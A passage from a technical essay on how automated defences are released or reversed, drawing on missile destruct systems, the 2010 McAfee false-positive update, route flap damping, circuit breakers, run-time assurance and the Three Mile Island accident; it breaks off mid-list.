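Theft of the codes is a more serious risk. Frankel suggested changing them periodically and storing them in separate groups, so that a spy at one site could compromise only part of the arsenal. He also suggested splitting each code between several centres, none of which could use it alone.

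As a last safeguard, he proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided on war, so that any destruct codes the enemy had obtained would no longer work.

This leaves a gap in the case of launch on warning, the practice of firing back before the enemy's missiles have landed. Frankel would have leaders withhold the disable code after such a launch so that they could use the roughly 20 minutes of flight to check whether the warning was right. If it was, an enemy with stolen codes could use those minutes to destroy the retaliating missiles. The leaders could send the disable code as soon as they confirmed the attack, but only if their communications had survived it.

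#### Readier to launch

Frankel thought the extra 20 minutes would make launch on warning more believable to an enemy, and so a better deterrent. He thought it unrealistic, given the nuclear history of the previous 40 years, to worry that a president might "play chicken" with missiles he could still destroy. But under the same rule for firing, even a careful president has reason to launch on weaker evidence if he can take the launch back.

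Retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted raised the more practical objection that the system would make their missiles more complicated and less reliable. At the time, missiles on American submarines did not even have the electronic locks that prevent a launch without a code from higher command. Frankel admitted that fitting those locks would cost much less than his own system. The commanders disliked the locks even more, perhaps because a lock stops a captain from firing, whereas a destruct signal only reverses a launch he has already made.

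#### The proposal since 1990

By 2024 the United States had still not built such a system. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who heads a technology company, argue that it should build one as part of Sentinel, the programme to replace its land-based missiles. They think earlier officials greatly underestimated how well engineers can protect a missile from tampering. Under their scheme, technicians could load new codes just before launch, so an enemy who had stolen the design would still lack the codes.

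Their figures for flight times can be used to estimate how often a destruct signal might arrive in time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel from the United States to Russia, and a submarine-launched missile takes about half as long. Hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals for most of the last minute of flight. If leaders took 10 minutes on average to discover a mistaken launch and another 5 to agree on and send the signal, it would arrive in time for about 91% of mistaken launches from land, but only 59% of those from submarines.

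Allen and Levin's case assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, which is open to some doubt. Borja (2020) cites a report on American weapon systems that found poor password management and unencrypted communications, and its authors confirmed that they had looked at nuclear systems among others. Other states would also have a strong motive to tamper with them. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reports that American officials were themselves considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems.

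Frankel's answer to the risk of someone guessing the codes is convincing. His answer to theft is weaker, but it may be good enough to preserve deterrence. An enemy planning a first strike would need working codes for nearly every missile, and would have to be confident that they hadn't just been changed. If it had codes for only a tenth of the arsenal, the rest could still retaliate. The dispute then depends on whether a mistaken launch is more likely than a theft on that scale, and nobody has good evidence about either.

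### Files, accounts and an update that could not be recalled

Network defences mostly change settings and move files, so an administrator can usually reverse what they do. Antivirus software can quarantine a suspect file by moving it to a place where it can't run, and releasing the file puts it back as it was. If the software deletes the file, the administrator needs a copy from somewhere else and loses any changes made since that copy.

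Reversal also requires a way to reach the affected machine. On 21 April 2010, the security company McAfee sent its customers a routine update to the file its software used to recognise viruses. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the American government's computer emergency team, warned that the update was misidentifying svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows, as malicious code. This happened on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, and when the antivirus software tried to clean the file, it disabled the computer.

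Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, collected reports from administrators during the day. Affected machines restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. Many organisations used McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator to distribute updates to all their computers, and it had apparently helped the bad file spread faster. It could not send the correction to the affected machines because they were no longer on the network.

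Staff had to start each computer in Windows' limited "safe mode", copy in the corrected file, replace svchost.exe if it was missing, and restart. McAfee advised customers to download its repair tool on a working computer and carry it over on portable media. BetaNews' *One very false positive* pointed out that portable media usually meant a USB stick, and that svchost.exe also ran the USB connection. One reader told Bruneau that the job would mean walking to 1,000 machines with a USB stick. Another repaired some computers remotely with a start-up script, which worked as long as the software had not deleted or moved svchost.exe.

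According to ABC13's *McAfee issues manual fix*, the repair tool looked for a spare copy of svchost.exe in two Windows backup folders, one after the other, and used the quarantined file only if neither had one.

#### Scale and recovery

McAfee estimated that less than half of one per cent of its business customers and a smaller share of its home users were affected, but would not say how many computers that meant. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported guesses as high as 300,000.

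Individual organisations gave firmer numbers. Reed (2010) reported that day, in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*, that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers at the university's health system and medical school went down. A spokeswoman said that patient care had not suffered, though some departments had to share computers or work on paper. But about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating people without traumas in their emergency rooms, according to CBS News, and some operations were postponed.

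According to Rugg (2010), in *Community Quickly Tames Technology Problem*, staff at Ithaca College believed the update had hit a majority of the college's Windows machines, and the college had solved most of its problems about 24 hours after the first call for help. IEEE Spectrum cites an estimate by the head of another security firm that each computer would take 30 minutes of manual work. At that rate, 8,000 machines would take 4,000 hours, or a full working week for 100 people.

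In Michigan, computers were at all three stages of an engagement at once. Staff remotely stopped the update before it reached the remaining machines, which cancelled the engagement for those machines with almost no effort. A computer that had received the faulty file but not yet acted on it needed only a corrected file. Once the software had removed svchost.exe, someone generally had to visit the machine.

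An analyst quoted in *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* (Prince, 2010) recommended waiting a few hours before installing such updates, to see whether anyone else reported trouble. Like holding back a launch, this extends the period when cancelling is easy but prolongs exposure to the threat, in this case the newest viruses. It also works only if someone else installs the update first and finds the fault.

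### How current products undo their actions

Early plans for automated network defence included little about undoing a mistake. *Intrusion Reaction* (LaPadula, 1998) catalogues ideal reactions for the US Air Force. It lists only two reactions to a false alarm: recording it and adjusting the detector to make false alarms less frequent. These are enough if the system recognises the false alarm before it acts, but neither restores a connection that the system has already cut because it mistook a harmless event for a verified attack.

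In 2026, Microsoft's Defender, a set of security tools for organisations, can automatically cut off devices and suspend user accounts during an attack. Microsoft says a customer's security team can undo every automatic action. In the version for smaller businesses, users do this by opening the history of actions, selecting the one to reverse and choosing "Undo". Microsoft reports, based on its own data from real use, that the detectors that trigger containment have a precision of 99% or higher, which would still allow up to one false engagement in every hundred.

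How much there is to reverse depends on where Defender acted. When it "contains" a user, the protected computers block that user's attempts to connect, but the account itself stays active. When it "disables" a user, it suspends the account. Some organisations keep accounts both on their own servers and in Microsoft's cloud. Defender then disables the account in both places, so fully reversing the action means re-enabling it in both. If the action was a mistake, containing the user leaves less to put right than disabling the account.

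In May 2026 Microsoft began a trial of automatic isolation, which blocks most of a workstation's network traffic. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends automatically after a set period, unless staff end it sooner. According to Microsoft, an isolated machine stays connected to the company's security services, so an administrator can still investigate it and send it commands. The computers that McAfee's update disabled in 2010 had lost the connection administrators needed to do this.

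### Blocks that other people have copied

A block may be in place on many machines besides the one that first detected the threat. In LaPadula's design, a workstation under attack alerts a central unit, which has a router block the hostile traffic. If the attack comes from outside that part of the network, the central unit passes the problem to the next level up. Anyone who later wants to lift the block has to send the correction along the same path, and any router that misses it will keep blocking the address.

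Withdrawing a block is manageable when one organisation controls every machine. Defender can block a suspect address on all the computers it protects, and the same system can withdraw the block from all of them. Withdrawal is much harder when outsiders have copied the block. Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example had reported its customer's address to a public block list that thousands of other websites download every night. The administrator could ask the list's owner to delete the entry, and the owner could do so within a minute. But each website would go on blocking the customer until its next download, and any that had added the address to a permanent list of its own would block it indefinitely. The wholesaler would not know which websites to ask to remove it.

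An expiry date on each entry would solve most of this, provided that the people who copy the list also copy the dates and obey them. The copies would then lapse without any message from the wholesaler, just as an air-defence unit that has lost contact can change its rules on schedule without a further order. However, an expiry date also releases real attackers on the same day as innocent customers.

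### What no retraction reaches

Deaths caused by an engagement, such as those in the Patriot shootings of 2003, cannot be reversed. A government can and should pay the families, but payment only compensates for the loss, so someone has to decide what the loss was worth and who will pay.

Those decisions tend to leave part of the loss uncovered. After its faulty update, McAfee offered to reimburse customers for the reasonable cost of repairing their computers. IEEE Spectrum noted that the offer did not appear to cover consequential damages, which are losses that followed from the breakdown, such as a shop's lost sales. Repair costs are easy to prove with an invoice, but it would be much harder to say what a patient in Rhode Island had lost through a postponed operation.

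Retraction also does not undo what other people did in response, such as the order that the wholesaler's customer placed elsewhere. With nuclear missiles, the response could be far worse than the original mistake. Early-warning satellites would detect the launch within about a minute, long before anyone could abort it. The other side might fire back while the missile was still in flight, and destroying the first missile would not stop the second. Frankel therefore wanted the control centre to have a direct line to the other country and to send it the missile's position and course, so that it could watch the destruction for itself.

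Trust may take longer to repair than any computer, even with an apology. One of Bruneau's readers recalled that his organisation had dropped McAfee immediately after a similar update about ten years earlier. Another had not been affected but had set the software to stop scanning svchost.exe as a precaution. McAfee could correct its update but could not remove that exception. Until the administrator remembered to do so, a real virus in that file could go unnoticed.

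## How an automatic stand-down would work

Fail2Ban's one-hour ban ends automatically, but its length is the same for an attacker as for a customer who has forgotten a password. A better automatic stand-down would look for evidence before releasing anyone, and would limit the damage if that evidence was wrong. Most of the parts it would need already exist in internet routers and business software.

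### From block to release

The program below could replace the fixed ban on the wholesaler's ordering site. It handles each address separately, and its numbers are only examples.

```
READY
    if 5 or more logins failed in the last 10 minutes:
        block the address
        wait = 5 minutes
        go to ENGAGED

ENGAGED
    if at most 1 login failed in the last 10 minutes,
    and this has been true for the whole of wait:
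        go to TRIAL

TRIAL
    let 3 login attempts through
    if 2 or more fail:
        block the address again
        double wait, up to 24 hours
        go to ENGAGED
    otherwise:
        lift the block and clear the count of failures
        go to STOOD DOWN

STOOD DOWN
    if this is the third full release in 24 hours:
        only send alerts until an administrator re-arms
    go to READY
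```

The release condition is at most one failed login in the last ten minutes. The dwell time, *wait*, is how long that condition must hold before the program acts on it. The program engages at five failures but releases only at one or fewer, a gap called hysteresis. If both thresholds were five, the program could block and unblock an address every few minutes as its count hovered around that number.

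When all traffic is blocked, though, no new failures reach the log and the old ones drop out of the count after ten minutes, so the release condition is little more than a timer. The evidence for standing down comes from the trial, a partial release that lets through just enough traffic to show who is sending it.

In the example of the customer's office, the five failed logins might come once a minute from 10:00 to 10:04, when the program blocks the address. By 10:13 only one failure is less than ten minutes old, and the trial begins five minutes later. Three of the staff log in successfully, so the office has full access again by about 10:20. The customer's buyer gave up on the site at 10:30 in the original example, so this release would have saved the order.

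The person who forgot the password could use up all three attempts. The program would then block the office again, and the next trial would not begin until about 10:40, too late for the order. But if each attempt from the office has an independent 10% chance of failing, the office passes the trial 97% of the time. An attacker guessing passwords almost never passes, so three attempts are better evidence of who is connecting than any number of quiet hours behind the firewall.

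The attacker gets three more guesses at each trial, but *wait* doubles after each failure, so the trials soon become rare. Eight trials fit in the first 24 hours, which gives the attacker 29 guesses, including the original five. The fixed one-hour ban allowed about 120 in the same time.

The rule for re-arming clears the old count, so that only new failures can set off the next block. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery fired as soon as commanders brought its launchers back to ready, because a false track was still pending. Under the same rule, the program loses permission to block an address that has passed three trials in a day, since the program has probably been blocking somebody harmless.

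### Four kinds of release condition

A program can stand down when a timer runs out, when the original trigger disappears, when it has positive evidence of safety, or when an authorised party sends a signal. Each method can cause the program to stand down when it shouldn't or fail to stand down when it should.

| Release condition | Releases too early if | Releases too late if |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The attack outlasts it | The threat ends sooner or was never real |
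| Loss of the original trigger | The defence hides the threat, or the attacker pauses | Something harmless keeps setting off the detector |
| Positive evidence of safety | The evidence is wrong, or an attacker can imitate it | A harmless party has no way to supply it |
| Signal from an authorised party | The sender is mistaken or an impostor | Nobody sends it, or the link is down |

A timer is the crudest of these methods, but it needs no information, so it still works after the sensors and communications have failed. Phalanx stands down when its trigger is gone. This works better for a gun that keeps searching than for a firewall that blocks the traffic it would need to see to tell whether the attack has ended.

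Positive evidence is usually the best guide, but somebody has to produce it. If the staff at the customer's office have gone home, nobody will log in and the trial will stay open until morning. That does no harm here, but it would be a serious problem if the blocked machine were a pump or a hospital server that could not produce that evidence while isolated. An authorised signal can draw on evidence from outside the system, but it brings back the delay that the automatic release was meant to avoid.

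Designers can also combine conditions. Suppose two tests each wrongly pass 10% of real threats and correctly pass 90% of harmless sources. A system that requires a source to pass both tests will release 1% of real threats and 81% of harmless sources. A system that requires it to pass only one will release 19% of real threats and 99% of harmless sources. These figures assume the tests are independent, but two programs that read the same firewall log would tend to make the same mistakes.

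The designer must also decide what happens if the evidence never arrives. The system can fall back on a timer, which eventually ends the defence, or on an authorised signal, which makes the system a latch, so the defence continues until that signal arrives.

### Route flap damping

The internet has had a defence with a fully automatic release since the mid-1990s. It protects routers from overload rather than from attackers. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose border routers exchange messages about which addresses they can reach. A router announces a route when it becomes available and withdraws it when it fails. Some routes "flap", or come and go repeatedly, perhaps because of a faulty link. Each change makes other routers recalculate their routes and pass the update on.

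Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, explain that an overloaded router could fail, which would add to the load on others. As a remedy, they describe giving each route a penalty that rises whenever the route is withdrawn and decays exponentially between withdrawals. When the penalty passes a cutoff, the router suppresses the route, meaning it stops using the route and announcing it to other networks. Once the penalty falls below a lower threshold, the router starts using and announcing the route again.

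With a penalty, a route that has been stable can change without delay. A fixed delay on all announcements would have been simpler, but to damp flapping it would have to last from tens of minutes to hours, and it would hold up stable routes too.

If a penalty stands at *P* and has a half-life of *H* minutes, then after *t* quiet minutes it is

*P* · 2^(−*t*/*H*).

It therefore reaches the reuse threshold *R* after *H* · log₂(*P*/*R*) minutes.

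*Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) lists the default settings of two router manufacturers. On Cisco's routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points to a route's penalty, a change in the route's details adds 500, and a fresh announcement adds nothing. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses a route when its penalty rises above 2,000 and reuses it when the penalty falls below 750. Three withdrawals in immediate succession would raise the penalty to 3,000, which would take 30 minutes to fall to 750.

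*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) plots a slightly slower case, in which a route flaps three times, two minutes apart.

| Minutes | Event | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First withdrawal | 1,000 |
| 2 | Second withdrawal | 1,912 |
| 4 | Third withdrawal; the router suppresses the route | 2,743 |
| 19 | No change for 15 minutes | 1,371 |
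| 32 | The router reuses the route | 750 |

The suppression lasts just over 28 minutes. If the reuse threshold were also 2,000, the suppression would last less than seven minutes, but the next withdrawal would immediately suppress the route again. With the lower threshold, a route that has just returned can fail once without the router suppressing it again.

Unlike Fail2Ban, a router keeps collecting evidence during the suppression, because its neighbour keeps sending updates about the route. Each new withdrawal raises the penalty and postpones the release. If the route is up, a long period without updates is therefore good evidence that it is stable. A route that is down cannot fail again, so the same silence is weak evidence of stability, and Villamizar and colleagues recommend letting the penalty decay more slowly while the route is unreachable.

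They also suggest suppressing an unstable route more readily when the router knows another way to the same destination. This follows the engagement rule given earlier, since suppression does less harm when there is a second route.

The suppression also has a time limit, which on Cisco's default settings is 60 minutes after the route becomes stable, however unstable the route was before. This caps the penalty at 750 × 2^(60/15), or 12,000 points.

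A slow, regular fault can escape altogether. If a route fails every *T* minutes, its penalty peaks at a level that approaches

1,000 / (1 − 2^(−*T*/*H*)).

For failures 15 minutes apart, this limit is exactly 2,000. The penalty never passes the cutoff, so the router would never suppress the route, even if the fault lasted a year.

#### Why it misfired

Damping was meant to leave a route alone if it failed only occasionally. Mao and colleagues showed that it could suppress such a route for up to an hour after a single failure and recovery.

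In their example, five networks are all connected to one another, and network 1 provides the route to some destination. Another network, X, connects only to network 5. When network 1 withdraws its route, network 5 still has routes on record through the other networks, although none of them works any longer. Network 5 announces a path through network 2 to X, then a longer one through 2 and 3, then one through 3, 4 and 2, and finally withdraws the route.

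X's router adds 500 points for each of the three changes of path and 1,000 for the withdrawal. After slight decay, the penalty is just under 2,500, so the router suppresses the route. Even if Network 1 restores its link soon afterwards, X cannot use the route until the penalty has fallen to 750, about 26 minutes after the withdrawal. X's router counted four changes from a single failure because the other routers were searching for another path.

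Mao's team reproduced the effect on Cisco and Juniper routers in a laboratory with only four networks. In simulations of larger groups, with every network connected to every other, the delay grew with the size of the group until it reached the 60-minute maximum. With damping switched off, the route was back within 30 seconds. In the five-network case, the route was suppressed only if the link was repaired within about 27 minutes, because after that the penalty had decayed.

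The simulations left out the commercial policies that limit which routes networks pass on, so they do not show how often this happened on the real internet. Mao's team proposed a different trigger, called selective flap damping, in which the router would ignore the steady sequence of path changes that normally follows a failure. This removed the problem in every arrangement of networks they tried.

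Releasing a route can also cause trouble. Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping works as intended only when a route keeps flapping, and that after only a few flaps the network takes longer than expected to settle. In their simulations, the false suppression that Mao's team had identified accounted for only 30% of the delay after a single flap. Much of the trouble came from routers releasing the same route at different times. When one router takes a route back, it sends its neighbours an update. This can raise their penalties and affect when they suppress or release the route, so a stand-down at one router can prolong the defence at another.

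#### New settings and old defaults

Many operators switched damping off. Pelsser and colleagues argued that operators could use it again with a much higher cutoff, which only needed to catch the few address blocks that caused the most messages. Their evidence was a week of measurements from 2010, in which 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages at a router.

| Cutoff | Address blocks suppressed | Share of all address blocks | Reduction in updates |
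|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the cutoff from 2,000 to 6,000 spares 90% of the address blocks that the router would otherwise suppress, but keeps about two-fifths of the reduction in updates. Pelsser's team recommended at least 6,000 for most operators who want damping and at least 12,000 for cautious ones. RIPE, a forum for European network operators, also recommended at least 6,000. Its figures for the share of address blocks suppressed are somewhat higher, at 2.1% for a cutoff of 6,000 and 0.63% for 12,000, but it reports the same reductions in updates.

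A higher cutoff also lets more regular faults through. By the formula above, a route would have to fail more than once every four minutes to exceed 6,000, and more than once every two minutes to exceed 12,000.

With Cisco's other defaults, a router using the cautious cutoff of 12,000 points would never suppress anything, because the 60-minute limit on suppression caps the penalty at 12,000 and the penalty has to exceed the cutoff. An operator has to raise the cap along with the cutoff. Pelsser's team warned about such caps and asked manufacturers to raise a separate, built-in one to at least 50,000. They also suggested a test mode, in which a router works out what it would suppress without suppressing it. That would show whether the router suppresses too much or nothing at all, and other automated defences could use the same method before anyone gives them permission to act.

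Pelsser's team described the default cutoff of 2,000 as overly aggressive but advised manufacturers to keep it so as not to disrupt existing networks. Operators therefore had to change the setting themselves to get the improvement.

Most networks that still used damping apparently kept the outdated defaults. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) made the first measurement of how widely networks use damping in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*. They repeatedly announced and withdrew test routes in bursts, then paused and watched how long each route took to reappear elsewhere. A long delay meant that some network on the path was damping, and they used statistical inference across many paths to work out which one. At least 9% of the networks they measured used damping, most of them with the outdated defaults. When they checked their method against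 known cases, it missed some networks that used damping but did not wrongly identify any.

That figure may be out of date, but it was still circulating in March 2026, when randy (2026) cited the same paper as its source on a mailing list for network operators.

### Letting a few requests through

In route flap damping, the router can put a route back into full use as soon as its penalty falls below 750, with no trial stage. Business software often uses a more gradual method called a software circuit breaker.

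Suppose an online shop sends each order to a separate payment service. If too many payments fail, the circuit breaker "opens" and the shop stops sending requests. This spares customers a long wait and gives the payment service a chance to recover. (The terms come from electrical wiring, where an open circuit carries no current and a closed one works normally.) After a set time, the breaker becomes "half-open" and lets a few requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens for another wait if they fail. Power companies test a line in a similar way after a fault.

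The half-open state limits the harm from releasing too early. If the shop takes 200 orders a second and needs ten seconds to notice that payments are still failing, a full release would produce 2,000 failed payments, while a trial with five requests can produce at most five.

But five requests are a small sample. If the payment service still fails half the time, the chance that *n* requests all succeed is 0.5^*n*, which is 50% for one request, 3% for five and 0.1% for ten. A healthy service is also more likely to fail a longer trial. If one payment in a hundred normally fails, ten in a row will succeed only about 90% of the time, so the shop may want to allow one failure.

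The trial also uses a very light load, so a service that copes with five requests might collapse again when 200 a second arrive. The shop can guard against this by restoring traffic in stages, perhaps 1% of orders, then 10%, then half, and going back a stage if failures rise.

This approach only works when the threat comes in small pieces. One more password guess does almost no harm, but a ship cannot let in just part of an anti-ship missile, so the evidence for a weapon has to come from sensors or people.

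### Handing control back

Some machines have two controllers, one that does the job well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple one that engineers trust to keep the machine safe. In this design, called run-time assurance, the trusted controller takes over when the other is about to cause an accident. The takeover is an engagement, and returning control to the first controller is a stand-down.

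For example, a warehouse cart might have a learned steering program and a safety controller that can only brake and reverse. At its top speed of 10 metres a second, the cart needs 10 metres to stop. The safety controller checks the distance to the wall ten times a second, so the cart can travel one metre between checks. The controller must therefore take over when the cart is 11 metres from the wall.

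Suppose the safety controller stops the cart, reverses it, and returns control as soon as the cart is more than 11 metres from the wall. If the steering program has a lasting fault, it may drive straight at the wall again, and the safety controller will have to take over almost immediately. The two could alternate like this for hours without the cart getting anywhere.

The test for returning control therefore has to be stricter than the test for taking it. The engineers might require enough room for the cart to stop even after the steering program has driven it at the wall at full speed for two seconds. The cart would travel 20 metres in those two seconds and need another 10 to brake, so the safety controller would keep control until the cart was 30 metres from the wall. Under this test, the steering program would never get control back in an aisle 25 metres long.

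Even with 30 metres of clear floor, the cart is safe only for the moment, because the steering program may still be faulty. A sensible design would therefore also limit the number of handovers. After three takeovers in an hour, for example, the safety controller would keep control until an engineer had examined the cart.

The program for the ordering site did the opposite, and gave up its permission to block after three releases in a day. The two systems differ because an office that keeps passing its trials was probably harmless all along, while a cart that keeps heading for the wall probably has a fault. A rule for re-arming therefore has to take into account whether the earlier engagements were justified.

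### Permission to lift a block

A network defence could also learn when to release instead of following numbers chosen by an administrator. Its designers would have it practise imposing and lifting blocks in a simulated network, and would score the results. The scoring largely determines when it releases. If it loses points for break-ins but not for shutting out customers, lifting a block can never improve its score. If it loses 100 points for a break-in and one for each hour of blocking, it should learn to lift the block once the chance of a break-in during the next hour falls below 1%. This is the earlier rule for stopping, with points in place of real losses, so the program will release at the right time only if the points reflect those losses.

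A program that has learned to release well still needs permission to release. *REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of rules of engagement for automated network defence. One program plans a response to an attack, and REGARD checks each planned action against rules that the organisation's experts have written. The rules divide actions into those the defence may take by itself, those that need a person's confirmation, and those it must never take. The team found no earlier system for automated responses that checked planned actions in this way. They demonstrated REGARD on a web system and a network-management system, with two rules for each.

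REGARD refuses any action that no rule covers. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. In one of the team's examples, a rule forbids deleting anything under a folder called "users", while another allows deleting the "admin" folder inside it. REGARD therefore refuses to delete "admin".

Both principles are sensible for actions that could do damage, but they can also prevent a stand-down and so prolong the harm from a mistaken block. A defence usually blocks an address by creating a firewall rule and lifts the block by deleting that rule. If the experts allow the defence only to create firewall rules, it can block customers but never let them back in. Even if they later add permission to delete expired blocks, a general ban on deleting firewall rules would still override it. Such a ban might have been written years earlier to stop an intruder from opening the network.

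Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives more work to the experts, who must write rules for every action the defence might need. As a precaution, the experts could write the rules in pairs, so that nobody could authorise a block without also saying who or what may lift it. The defence could also give each block an expiry time when creating it, which the firewall itself would enforce. The block would then end without a further request to REGARD, even if the program that imposed it had crashed.

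## Reactors, power lines and aircraft: what happens under each rule of release

Once triggered, a nuclear plant's emergency systems stay engaged until a person resets them. A power line that has shut off automatically will usually switch back on within seconds, and some aircraft take control from the pilot and return it automatically. All three have been in service long enough to show what their release rules do in practice.

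The automatic safety systems in reactors, power lines and aircraft protect against accidents, such as a broken pipe or a branch on a power line, rather than against an enemy who could wait for the pumps to stop or learn how often the current will return. These cases are therefore good evidence about bad sensors, badly chosen release conditions and confused operators, but they provide little evidence about an opponent who studies the release condition to exploit it.

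### The reactor standard

Safety systems in American reactors follow IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Under clause 5.2, once a safety system starts, automatically or by hand, it must complete its protective action. Returning the system to normal then requires "deliberate operator action."

Suppose a sensor reads low for two seconds and triggers a valve that needs ten seconds to close. The valve must close fully even though the reading has recovered, because a flickering signal could otherwise leave it half open, which suits neither normal running nor an emergency.

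Even this strict latch allows part of the stand-down to be automatic, because the clause lets equipment switch itself off. Engineers voting on the 1980 edition asked whether it forbade this, and the drafters changed the text to separate controlling an action, which includes ending it, from returning the system to normal. A pump could therefore stop when a tank is full and start again when the level drops, without an operator. A person is needed only to take the system out of its emergency state.

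The clause has legal force because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the standard into its regulations. Travers (1999), in *Amendment to SECY-98-294*, sent the commissioners a rule that made the 1991 edition mandatory for new designs and new plants. Existing plants could adopt it or keep the requirements they already had. For plants with construction permits issued after 1 January 1971, those requirements came from an older standard, IEEE 279, which also required completion. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the NRC's predecessor, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, applies the completion requirement to actions an operator starts by hand.

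The NRC (2025) has proposed adopting the 2018 edition for power reactors of all types and invited comments until 17 February 2026. It expects the change to make applications more efficient without affecting safety. Until a final rule takes effect, the 1991 edition binds new applicants.

### A reset button that did too much

A latch has to be reset, and the reset can go wrong too. The NRC's *Bulletin 80-06* (1980) describes a fault that the Virginia Electric and Power Company reported in November 1979 at its North Anna plant. After an emergency injection of cooling water, operators press a reset button to clear the signal that started it. At North Anna, the button also moved some ventilation dampers back to their normal positions. The company and its engineers then found the same flaw in the reset button for the system that reduces pressure inside the containment, the sealed building around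 the reactor.

| Equipment | Effect of pressing reset |
|---|---|
| Dampers that seal off the control room's air supply | They opened |
| Dampers that send air from the safety-equipment area through filters | They let the air bypass the filters |
| Fans in the containment's air coolers | They restarted |
| Pumps that spray water inside the containment | They never started, if the operator pressed reset within about three minutes |

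The last of these is the most troubling, because the spray pumps start after a delay. An operator who pressed the button early would have cancelled the spray before it began.

Similar circuits turned up at two other plants, Surry and Beaver Valley, which had the same engineering firm. The firm and the company prepared a redesign in which a reset clears the signal but leaves all equipment in its emergency position. The NRC accepted the redesign and told all operating plants to look for the same fault. Simplified logic diagrams did not always match what the builders had installed, so the plants had to check the detailed wiring drawings and then test the equipment. They had to report under oath within 90 days.

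The operator pressed the button deliberately, but meant only to clear a signal. The same press made the circuit undo the defence. Requiring a person to act is a safeguard only if the person knows everything the action will do.

### Three Mile Island

Leaving release to a person also assumes that the person will keep the defence going for as long as it is needed. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling less than three minutes after it started.

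The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days later, contains a preliminary chronology, and later investigation filled in some of the detail.

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pumps supplying water to the steam generators stop, just after 4 a.m. |
| 3–6 seconds | A relief valve opens to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system |
| About 10 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
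| 12–15 seconds | The pressure has dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4½ minutes | Operators stop one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| About 6 minutes | Water in the cooling system starts to boil |
| 1 hour 15 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | Operators turn off the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating badly |
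| 1¾–2 hours | The core begins to overheat |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators resume strong injection, but for only 18 minutes |

The reactor had shut down, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel. Over the first 100 minutes the cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its water. That averages 320 gallons a minute, less than a third of what the emergency pumps had been supplying. If the operators had left the pumps on, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

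#### What misled the operators

The operators thought the system had too much water because the level was high in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system and normally has steam at the top. In ordinary running, a high level there means that the system has plenty of water. But the open valve was on top of this tank. As the reactor lost water, the pressure fell and water in the reactor turned to steam, which pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer and raised the level.

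Their training made the mistake more likely. Instructors had taught them never to let the system "go solid", which means to fill completely with water, leaving no steam to cushion changes in pressure. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the pumps, later said the fast-rising level had convinced him that too much water was being injected.

A light on the control panel also made the relief valve seem closed, though it showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have suggested a leak, but it had often been hot before because one of the valves there leaked slightly. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell over two hours behind.

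Still, the control room had the information the operators needed. Pressure was falling while temperature stayed constant, which pointed to a leak. The best argument for involving people in ending a defence is that they can add evidence, but here they used less than the plant could display. An automatic release based on the pressurizer level would have made the same error without delay.

The same crew also stopped automatic equipment for a good reason. About seven and a half minutes into the accident, a pump started sending water from the containment floor to another building. Frederick did not know where the water was coming from and worried that it might be radioactive, so he recommended turning the pumps off. The crew did so 39 minutes into the accident, by which time as much as 8,000 gallons may have left the containment. Nobody had programmed the pumps to respond to the source of the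 water. A ban on interfering with automatic equipment would have prevented the crew's worst decision, but a broad enough ban would also have prevented this one.

#### A warning that never reached the plant

The same mistake had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection. No serious harm followed because the plant was running at only 9% power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

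More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox realized what might have happened at full power and recommended letting operators stop the injection only if one of two conditions was met. Either the plant's low-pressure pumps had been running steadily for ten minutes and supplying more water than the high-pressure pumps could, or the cooling system was back to normal pressure and no hotter than normal. Neither condition was met when Frederick cut back the flow, but nobody had sent the advice to the companies running the reactors.

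### When operators may stop the pumps

*Bulletin 79-05A* gave plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors a similar rule. After low pressure has started the high-pressure pumps, they must run until one of two conditions is true:

- Both low-pressure pumps are delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, and the situation has been stable for 20 minutes.
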